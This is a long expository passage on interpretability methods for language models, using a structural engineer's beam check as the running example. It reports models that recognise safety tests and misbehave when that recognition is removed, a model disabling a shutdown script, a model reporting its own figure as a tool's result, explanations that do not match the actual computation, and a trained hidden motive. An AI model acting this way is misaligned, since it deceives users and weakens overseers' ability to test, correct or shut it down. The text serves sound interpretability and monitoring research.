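In the best-known result of this method, the model added 36 and 59 using several paths in parallel. One path estimated the sum's rough size. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 fed into a feature for sums near 92. Another path found the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 fed into a feature for that pair of endings, which fed into one for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

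The feature for the pair of endings works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such an entry. Before its threshold, a feature's score is a sum of one contribution from each input. It follows that

score(1, 4) + score(2, 3) = score(1, 3) + score(2, 4)

If a feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side would be positive, so the feature would also have to be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No feature can therefore detect that the sum is 5 in one step from the two numbers, and the table entries provide the intermediate step.

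Interventions largely confirmed the graph. When the features for an ending of 6 were suppressed, the last-digit path was disrupted, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the features for an ending of 9 gave 91. Adding 9 + 9 in the last place would explain the 98, but the same logic predicts 92 in the second case.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the question in ordinary words, got "95", and asked the model how it had reached that answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the "95" in this conversation and found the same features as before, with no carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that rewarded right answers regardless of method.

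In a calculation note, therefore, a statement of method written after the answer describes how people do such calculations. It may be correct and still not help a reader predict how the model behaves. The two methods of adding also produce different errors. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, whereas the model with a damaged last-digit path got 98. A checker who uses the stated method to decide which mistakes to look for could look for the wrong ones.

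However, carrying the one, as the note describes, is a valid way to get 95, and a design record needs a valid calculation. The case is not evidence against a chain of thought, because the model gave its answer in one word and explained it afterwards. If it had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", it could have used those tokens to produce the answer. The case also covers only one sum in a model from 2024.

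The same features were also active in less obvious cases. The table entry for endings of 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the next cost in a column that rises by a constant amount, and when it predicted the year of a journal citation from the volume number. An engineer who sees a model continue a table of loads could easily mistake the addition for copying.

A second case from Lindsey and colleagues is closer to that of the engineer who mentions an IPE 330. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it could not do internally, and the user said they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine. According to the graph, it had divided the user's 4 by 5 to find an intermediate value that would lead to the suggested answer. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the model's working changed to match. In an easier problem that required the square root of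 0.64, the model did use the square root of 64, and a wrong suggestion did not change its working. So the method can sometimes separate a faithful chain of thought from an unfaithful one, although the researchers chose these prompts with a good idea of what they would find.

### Training a model to have readable parts

Researchers use attribution graphs to interpret networks that were not designed to be interpretable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead change the network itself. They train small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and little capacity to mix concepts.

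To see whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and they could explain all of it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and attention carries that record to the end of the string.

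The most useful result for an engineer concerns nested lists, where the model has to decide whether to close one bracket or two. The circuit marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. The average shrinks as a list gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An engineer can learn from this kind of explanation the range in which a model's method is valid. If someone could show in the same way that a model sizes beams by span-to-depth ratio, an engineer would know not to trust it when the load doubles.

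Gao and colleagues describe weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and expect that they will probably never match the leading models. Keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a problem, and Llama-3.3 70B has roughly a thousand times as many. Even in models this small, each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day. They have early results on linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that the sparse model could serve as a readable stand-in. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones have a meaning of their own, far more than in ordinary models.

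A language model can also be built with a concept bottleneck, a layer trained so that each unit represents one concept from a list the developers chose. The later layers work from those units. In a model for beams, one unit might stand for "deflection governs". An engineer could read its value, or change it and see whether the chosen section changes. Because the developers label the units in advance, nobody has to guess afterwards what they represent.

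The design restricts the model to the considerations on the list. Developers can recover some of the lost ability by adding an unlabelled channel beside the named concepts, but part of the answer may then depend on information in that channel, which nobody can interpret. A bottleneck can also show that the model treated deflection as the governing criterion, but it doesn't show how the earlier layers produced that result.

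### How much of the computation a graph captures

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained reader usually needs an hour or two to understand a graph in outline, plus time for the tests. Each graph explains only one token, and a beam derivation has hundreds of tokens.

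The replacement model is also a rough copy of the original. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 11.5% for a smaller research model. The error nodes contain everything the features fail to reconstruct. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the smaller model with features in place of its neurons and no error nodes, it chose the same next token as the original only half the time, on a test set that left out the easiest tokens. Suppressing a feature had similar effects in the replacement and original models one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

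Because the method fixes the attention shares, it does not explain why the model attends to one part of the prompt rather than another, which matters a great deal for design choices. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates. The graph traced the answer "B" to the option marked B in the prompt, but it did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right date, because that step took place in the attention calculation. Choosing a section from a table pasted into the prompt is much the same kind of task. In the cosine case, the method also could not explain why the model attended to the user's suggestion.

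Cross-layer features may introduce their own error. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* shows, in a toy model built from logical operations, that the transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a set of one-step shortcuts that give the same output. The sparsity penalty can encourage this, and there are preliminary signs of it in real language models. If it is common, the question about the IPE 330 becomes harder to answer. Calculating a section differs from recalling one largely because it takes more steps, so a graph that leaves out the intermediate steps could make a calculation look like recall.

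### Whether features are the right units

The quality of a graph is limited by the quality of its features. Zhang and Wang tested hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the features contributing most to the activations tend to be less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. Most evaluations weight every feature equally, so a dictionary of features can score well even when those that contribute most mix several concepts.

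Researchers can mislabel features too. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but at first they thought it represented sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually followed. They could correct the label by checking the feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can run such a complete check on a feature that seems to mean "the top flange is restrained".

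If features were the model's real parts, training a second dictionary on the same model should find them again. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that many features change when only the random starting point of training changes, and that longer training does not fix this. Features that don't recur can still be given plausible labels. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) repeats the test for transcoders, the type of dictionary that attribution graphs use. In most of the settings tested, more than half of the features that two runs shared were close copies of single neurons in the original model. Larger dictionaries added few new features that both runs found. This suggests that much of what is reproducible in a transcoder could already be read from the neurons.

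Work on the graphs themselves gives a more mixed picture:

- *CircuitSteer* (2026) built circuits for two behaviours, toxic text and sycophancy, from different random samples of examples. The circuits had 77% of their connections in common for the first and 58% for the second. Their combined effect on the model hardly varied.
- *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared graphs for the same concept across 100 prompts. They differed at the edges but shared a core, whose features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.
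- *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that in one well-known study the circuits that researchers actually interpreted scored only 0.21 for faithfulness, on a scale where 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's performance.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, identifies one cause of wrong predictions. The TopK autoencoders tested keep only 16 or 32 features at a time, and many others score just below the cutoff. Removing a single feature at one layer changed which features made the cutoff at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Standard graphs are calculated as if the selection stayed the same. In one pair of autoencoders, the standard graph's median error was 0.739, where predicting no change would score 1. When Li recalculated the selection, the error fell to 0.121. But the corrected version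 was worse at predicting the effect on the model's output, at least on the one grammar task tested. Li used very small models, and Anthropic's transcoders apply a fixed threshold to each feature instead of a TopK cutoff, so the size of the error may be different in other systems.

The evidence supports using a graph to suggest a main route that an intervention can then confirm. It gives much less support to reading each line in the graph as a fact about the model, the way an engineer reads a load path diagram.

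### Google DeepMind's change of direction

At the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). He had already told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

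The team's reasons in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* come largely from its own experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how well they reconstructed activations with few features. The scores improved, but the team could not say what a given score was good for. It learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had expected a classifier built on a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they are looking for, it recommends collecting examples and using simpler methods.

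Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in a set of safety tests, because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features did no better at this than a direction found by simpler means. DeepMind's team did not need to examine activations when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The team read the chain of thought, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused the model, and clarified the prompt. The model then always complied.

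One commenter on the post objected to the change, arguing that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that nobody could have named a practical use for them in advance. The team concedes that ambitious reverse-engineering might still succeed and does not want all such work to stop.

For an engineer, the new direction means answering one specific question, such as "Did my suggestion influence the section?", instead of pursuing the more ambitious goal of explaining the full computation. DeepMind would advise trying prompts and reading the chain of thought before using any internal method.

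### What exists for engineering

Internal methods have made more progress on networks that do physics than on chat models doing engineering. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on 36 physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation directly. They covered 12 equations and compared the autoencoders' features with solutions they had computed independently. Some features closely followed a shock wave or a moving front, with correlations of up to 0.98.

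They took more care than most to rule out coincidence, since any smooth network contains patterns that resemble smooth physics. They also ran every test on untrained networks and on networks trained for other equations. For the Burgers equation, which describes a simple fluid with shocks, a linear formula applied to the last layer recovered the diffusion term with an R² of 0.66, while 95% of the comparison networks scored below 0.08. Networks that had failed to solve their equation lacked this structure, so the method could help an engineer identify what a failed model had missed. The reconstruction explained more than 99.9% of the variance, but about 170 of the 512 features were active at a typical point, so the resulting explanation is long.

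Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, studied a surrogate, a network that imitates a slow fluid dynamics solver. Such surrogates can predict the right vortices behind a cylinder but gradually get their timing wrong. The researchers found pairs of features that oscillate together and rotated them to shift the timing, without retraining the network. This reduced the squared error by 26.1%, compared with 16.0% using principal components, a standard statistical method, and 4.1% using the raw activations. The target was the surrogate's own prediction shifted in time, so the experiment shows that the features give control over timing but does not test the correction against measurements.

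These networks are easier to study than a chat model because their inputs and outputs are physical quantities, and researchers can use a reference solution to see what a feature ought to look like. A researcher studying a chat model has no reference field to compare with a feature for "the usual depth for this span".

An engineer who wants to look inside a language model needs one with open weights. If someone has already trained transcoders for the model, the open-source package *circuit-tracer* can compute attribution graphs, display them in a browser and let the user change features to test them. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets visitors browse features and graphs for several open models. Customers of closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 can do none of this. Anthropic's researchers could trace Claude 3.5 Haiku because it was their own company's model.

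A design office with a suitable open model could trace the token "330" at loads of 20 kN/m and 40 kN/m, and see whether the main path leads back to the required second moment of area, the span or the engineer's own message. None of the studies above traces a full engineering decision by a language model. The calculations they trace are only a few steps long, and the prompts already set the assumptions, which are often what most needs explaining for a real beam.

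## Tools that turn internal states into text

Attribution graphs take too long to read to be used for tracing a whole beam derivation. Since late 2025, researchers have been building tools meant to describe what an activation contains in a few sentences or a short list of words, which an engineer could read straight away. Such a description cannot show how the model got from the load to the beam section. It might show that the engineer's suggestion was present in the model's activations when it chose the section, even if the written reasoning never mentions the suggestion.

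### Training a model to describe activations

The most ambitious of these tools is the natural language autoencoder. It comes from Anthropic, where Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested it on three Claude models. Like a sparse autoencoder, it rewrites an activation in a readable form and then tries to rebuild the activation from that form. Here the readable form is ordinary text. Two language models do the work, and both start as copies of the model under study:

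- The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that contains a placeholder token. The software puts the activation h in the placeholder's position, and the verbaliser writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
- The reconstructor reads only the description. It consists of the model's layers up to the one that h came from, plus a final learned step that turns its last activation into an estimate of h, written AR(z).

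Training adjusts both models to make this loss small:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

E stands for the average over many activations and descriptions, and the researchers first scale every activation to a length of one. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and that the reconstructions lie at 0.15 from the originals. The score is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned h̄ would score 0.

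An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never processed a late-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and write short summaries of what a language model would probably be considering at each cutoff. They then trained the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

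The second stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no summaries. The verbaliser writes descriptions, and training makes those with a small reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor learns from the new descriptions at the same time, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from readable prose. Scores rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the number of training steps, and the final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

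### Why a false description can reconstruct well

The loss has no term for what the text means, so the two models could learn a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the score went up. To check for such a code in the finished versions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

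A description succeeds if it leads the reconstructor to roughly the right activation, so a false statement about the right subject can succeed. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage does not mention. The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more on average than deleting a false one, but false claims on a relevant subject had more effect than unrelated ones. In a conversation about a beam, "the deflection limit is span/250" might reconstruct the activation almost as well as "span/360".

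The verbaliser is also a complete language model, so it can add plausible details that the activation doesn't contain. If an activation indicates a steel beam, the verbaliser might add that deflection governs, because deflection often governs steel beams. A feature in a sparse autoencoder is a simple calculation on the activation and has less scope for invention. The warm start may also encourage invention, since its summaries were one model's prediction of what another would be processing. At a score of 0.6 to 0.8, the descriptions leave out 20% to 40% of the variance, which could include the information that determined the answer.

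### Testing descriptions against behaviour

Because reconstruction is not enough, the researchers also tested whether the descriptions predict or change what a model does. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description was full of references to a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results, Δ, to the model's own activation at the line break:

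h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, however, and some of the new lines made little sense.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may just have pushed the model towards that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model in the same way, it gave odd numbers more often. This steering had a larger effect than steering in a random direction. But the behaviour is fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's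 public interface.

A case of language switching is better evidence, because it led to a correct prediction about the training data. Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer long before the model began writing in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The conversation with the Russian answer included the word "vodka", but the references to Russian began before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

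In the case that matters most to engineers, a user gave Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 while reading the question and went back to that number instead of using the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this account, showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

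In this test the model was right and the tool was wrong, but in a design office it will usually be the other way round. If a chat model runs a finite-element program and then reports a deflection, it may present its own estimate as the program's output. Anyone with the program's output can catch this by comparing the two figures. The internal evidence suggests a likely cause, and that the problem is most common when the calculation is easy enough for the model to do without writing out the steps.

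Descriptions can also pick up things that the written reasoning leaves out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, describes a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while programming. The descriptions indicated that the model recognised the test 16% of the time, but its text never mentioned this. In ordinary conversations the figure was below 1%. In a scenario about blackmail, however, the model's text referred to a test more often than the descriptions did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written remark did not reflect it. A description that does not mention the engineer's suggestion is therefore weak evidence that the suggestion played no part.

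Natural language autoencoders help investigators, but success rates are low even with them. Anthropic trained a hidden motive into a small Claude model and had an AI agent look for it. Without access to the training data, the agent found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one.

### Which statements to believe

The researchers call the verbaliser's false statements confabulations. In the couplet experiment, for example, a description quoted a line about a white jacket, but the line was not in the prompt. To find out which statements deserve more trust, they ran the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out the claims it could check against the text and judged each one.

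Claims about the general theme of a passage were right more often than claims about specific details such as quotations. This is a problem for engineers because design records consist largely of specific details. A description may correctly identify that the model was dealing with beam deflection but get the span, the limit and the section wrong.

The researchers also compared the descriptions of the last ten tokens in each text and found that claims that appeared in several descriptions were more likely to be true. However, neighbouring activations come from nearly the same context, so repetition is not independent confirmation. Checking how much each claim contributes to the reconstruction helps a little, but the results are too noisy to judge whether a particular claim is true.

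All these measurements concern claims about the text the model had read. The same check doesn't work for claims about what the model was doing with that text, so their error rate is unknown. More training may not help, because the rate of checkable false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Anthropic reads the descriptions for themes and looks for support from an independent method before trusting a finding.

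### Asking questions about an activation

An autoencoder's description may not cover the point an engineer cares about. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) take a more direct approach in *Activation Oracles* and train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. They developed an idea that Pan and colleagues proposed in 2024.

The training needs questions with known answers, which researchers can supply when they know the text behind an activation. A blog post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes the training set, which has about a million examples. In about 600,000 of them, the oracle must identify words before or after a given position in a document. In another 300,000 it must recover a model's instructions, and 60,000 are question-answer pairs. Researchers hope that an oracle with such varied training will also answer questions whose answers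 nobody knows.

Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a model that learned to give hints for a secret word without ever writing it, and an oracle that could extract the word from the model's activations. On four tests, the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that use a model's internals, and came first on three, according to MATS, the research programme that co-author Karvonen belonged to.

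Later tests were less encouraging. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, researchers gave a model a logic puzzle that lacked a key piece of information, and the oracle could not identify what was causing the model trouble. It did better at explaining why a reasoning model had abandoned a line of thought, but a follow-up experiment suggested that it was mostly repeating keywords from the nearby text. On topics that Chinese models censor, its answers came largely from its own general knowledge. It had some success on narrower tasks closer to its training, such as choosing among several plausible reasons why a model had changed its line of reasoning.

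When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into oracles, simple rewordings of the questions moved the scores by up to 10% in either direction. An oracle can also guess the answer from the question itself. If asked whether the user's suggestion influenced the choice of beam, it could answer yes because suggestions often do, whatever the activation contains. *Building better activation oracles* improves the training and releases a broad set of tests, but reports only marginal gains in capability.

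### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens returns single words and does not use a second language model. Anthropic published it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens is designed to find which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes that gives the change in each output number for a small change in each input number. For every layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

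J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)]

The method measures how the activation at token t affects the final layer at token t′, which is either the same token or a later one, and averages this effect over token positions and 1,000 prompts. For example, if a small push in one direction raises the score for "deflection" by three times the size of the push in one prompt and by exactly its size in another, the average slope is 2. Averaging keeps the model's general tendency to write a word and removes much of what is specific to one prompt.

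To read an activation, the lens applies this average in place of all the remaining layers:

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J(ℓ)h))

The norm function rescales the result, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its last activation into a score for every token. The words with the highest scores form the report. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and introspect, the report included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the reply.

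The researchers also checked whether the model uses the activations that the lens detects. When they suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these activations with the small part of brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning.

The basic version covers only single-token words, so it could list "deflection" if the model's vocabulary has a token for it, but not "lateral-torsional buckling". In roughly the first third of the layers, its lists are mostly noise, and in the last few, they give only the next word. It also relies on average slopes, which may not hold for a given prompt.

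Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improvement from October called the J++ lens. Some token positions have very noisy slopes that spoil the average. The new version sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also filters out spurious words. Reading an activation still takes one matrix per layer, and the J++ lens found the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably. In a beam calculation, these might be the bending moment or the governing criterion. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the work as preliminary.

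### What each tool needs and returns

| | Natural language autoencoder | Activation oracle | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Warm start, then reinforcement learning on two language models | Training one language model on about a million examples with known answers | Averaging slopes over 1,000 prompts |
| Input | An activation | Activations and a question | An activation |
| Output | Several short passages of text | An answer in words | A ranked list of single tokens |
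| Typical error | Invented details | Guesses based on the question or nearby words | Missing concepts that need several tokens |

The autoencoder needs by far the most compute. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion weights, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each reading produces about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 300-token derivation would produce 150,000.

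All three tools require the model's weights. Neuronpedia hosts ready-made autoencoders and lenses for several open models, and anyone can try them in a browser. The demo for *Activation Oracles* runs on a free GPU.

### A hypothetical reading of the beam

Suppose a design office runs an open model, and an engineer writes, "I was thinking of an IPE 330. What size do I need?" An IPE 330 is too small for the 40 kN/m load, but the model recommends it anyway and gives a fluent derivation. The readings below are invented.

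Over the last few tokens before the model first names a section, the autoencoder's descriptions might repeatedly mention a user who has proposed a size and wants it confirmed. The Jacobian lens might rank "330" and "confirm" near the top without listing "deflection". An oracle's answer might be that the section came from the user's message.

All three readings would agree, but the suggestion might still have had no influence. Because the suggestion is in the prompt, the model's activations will probably represent it whether or not the model uses it. The oracle might only be repeating a nearby keyword. The model could instead have relied on the span-to-depth rule, which also leads to the IPE 330.

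To test whether the user's suggestion drove the choice, the engineer would need to change the activation and see whether the choice changes. As in the couplet experiment, the engineer would edit the description so that the user proposes no section, reconstruct an activation from each version, and add the difference to the original activation. A correct calculation at this load leads to the IPE 400, which has a second moment of area of 23,130 cm⁴, above the required 19,286 cm⁴. If the edit often moves the model to a larger section and random directions of the same size do not, the suggestion probably drove the choice. If the edit has no effect, the engineer learns little, since steering failed about half the time even in the published example.

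The same test would be useless at 20 kN/m, where a correct calculation also leads to the IPE 330. At either load, deleting the suggestion from the prompt and running the model again would take much less effort than working with activations, and is worth doing first.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks, but over the past year has moved towards research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*.

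One reason is the worry that written reasoning will become less informative as models do more without it, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5.2. The team also has to investigate real incidents, including AI cyberattacks on people and systems. These investigations often depend on what led a model to take one particular action. The question about the IPE 330 is closer to this than to mapping the whole network.

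According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that do this, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can be useful at that level of reliability because it only has to flag cases for someone to examine. An engineer with access to the model's weights could use the same tools to decide which of its calculations to check first, but should not cite their output in a design record as the reason for choosing a beam.

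## The view that experiments from outside explain enough

An engineer who suspects that a model copied the IPE 330 from the prompt can delete it and ask again. This takes a minute and needs no access to the weights, so it works on closed chat models. People who favour this approach compare it to testing a steel beam. A laboratory can measure how the beam deflects without modelling the crystals in the steel, and an engineer can likewise change a model's inputs, record the outputs and infer what the answer depends on.

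If only the suggestion changes and the section changes too, the suggestion influenced the section, regardless of the written reasoning. Such experiments also show how the answer changes with the load or span, which matters for the next job. They do not show which internal steps connect the input to the answer, but on this view an engineer rarely needs to know that.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

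The best-known methods for crediting an output to its inputs are older than today's chat models. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many small changes to one input, records how the complex model f responds, and fits a simple model g to the results. In the form that Atakishiyev and colleagues give, it chooses the g that minimises

L(f, g; N) + λΩ(g)

where L measures how far g departs from f on inputs N close to the original, Ω(g) measures the complexity of g, and λ sets the trade-off. If g gives each sentence of a prompt a weight, those weights are the explanation. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee's SHAP linked such weights to Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley had devised in 1953 to share a payoff among cooperating players. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains that one version of SHAP mostly samples inputs that contain very few of the players or nearly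 all of them, because the effect of a single player is easiest to see there.

For a chat model, the players can be items in the prompt. Let v(S) be the share of runs in which the model recommends a particular section when the prompt contains only the items in the set S. With n items in total, the Shapley value of item i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. This is the same as adding the items in every possible order and averaging the change that i makes when it arrives.

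Suppose a prompt can include the load data, a colleague's suggestion of a section, both or neither. In this invented example, the model recommends that section with a probability of 0.10 with neither, 0.40 with the data alone, 0.70 with the suggestion alone and 0.90 with both.

- The data add 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 if they come first and 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 if they come second, an average of 0.25.
- The suggestion adds 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 if it comes first and 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 if it comes second, an average of 0.55.

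The two shares sum to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90. The suggestion has more than twice the influence of the data. The data's share of 0.25 means only that their presence made the recommendation more likely, not that the model calculated anything with them.

A simpler method removes one item at a time from the full prompt. Here it gives 0.20 for the data and 0.50 for the suggestion, which leaves 0.10 of the rise unexplained. It fails badly when two items are redundant. If either item alone raised the probability to 0.90 and adding the other changed nothing, this method would give zero for both, as if neither mattered, whereas the Shapley values would be 0.40 each.

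Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine what happens to these sums when the model's answers vary from run to run. The formula uses most values of v more than once, with opposite signs. If the software queries the model again each time, the values no longer cancel and the shares may not add up. Storing one answer for each set restores the sum, but can make the model look more consistent than it is. An engineer can avoid both problems by running each version of the prompt many times and storing the average.

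*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) studies a case similar to the colleague's suggestion. It tests anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull an estimate towards it. One prompt says that a roulette wheel landed on 10 or 65, then asks what percentage of African countries are in the United Nations. The study divides each prompt into four fields, one of which is the anchor, and runs all 16 combinations on six small open models. It calculates each field's contribution using Banzhaf values, which are related to Shapley values but weight every combination equally and do not guarantee that the contributions add up to the total effect. The higher anchor usually raised the estimates, but the anchor's calculated contribution did not always rise with them. An engineer should therefore look at the raw results for each prompt as well as the calculated contributions.

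### Predicting how the beam should change

An engineer can use knowledge of how a beam behaves to make a more specific test. If the written derivation produced the answer, the answer should change with the inputs as the formulas require. Software testers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines it as stating a relation between two inputs and the relation that should then hold between their outputs, and reporting a fault if the first relation holds but the second does not. The method suits problems in which, according to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), the right output may be unknown or too expensive to obtain. For example, an engineer who doesn't know the correct section for a beam still knows that doubling the load cannot make a smaller section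 sufficient.

Suppose the engineer's prompt mentions an IPE 330 and says the 20 kN/m load includes the beam's own weight. The model may have calculated the section, used the span-to-depth ratio of 18, or copied the IPE 330 from the prompt. The engineer writes down what results to expect from each route before running the tests, because every answer will come with a fluent derivation and any result is easy to explain afterwards.

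| Change to the prompt | Calculation | Span-to-depth ratio | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | IPE 330 | IPE 330 | IPE 330 |
| Span of 8 m | IPE 400 | IPE 450 | IPE 330 |
| Load of 40 kN/m | IPE 400 | IPE 330 | IPE 330 |
| No suggestion | IPE 330 | IPE 330 | No clear prediction |
| Span written as 6,000 mm | IPE 330 | IPE 330 | IPE 330 |

At 8 m, a faithful derivation would give a moment of 20 × 8²/8 = 160 kNm. The required second moment of area grows with the cube of the span, to about 22,857 cm⁴, and the IPE 400 just passes with 23,130 cm⁴. The span-to-depth ratio instead gives a depth of 444 mm, which is closest to the IPE 450.

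The margin is so small that the beam's own weight matters. If the model adds 0.65 kN/m for the weight of the IPE 400, the requirement rises to about 23,600 cm⁴ and a correct calculation also gives the IPE 450, so the test no longer distinguishes calculation from the rule of thumb. A span of 10 m is safer, because calculation gives the IPE 500 with or without the beam's weight, while the rule gives the IPE 550.

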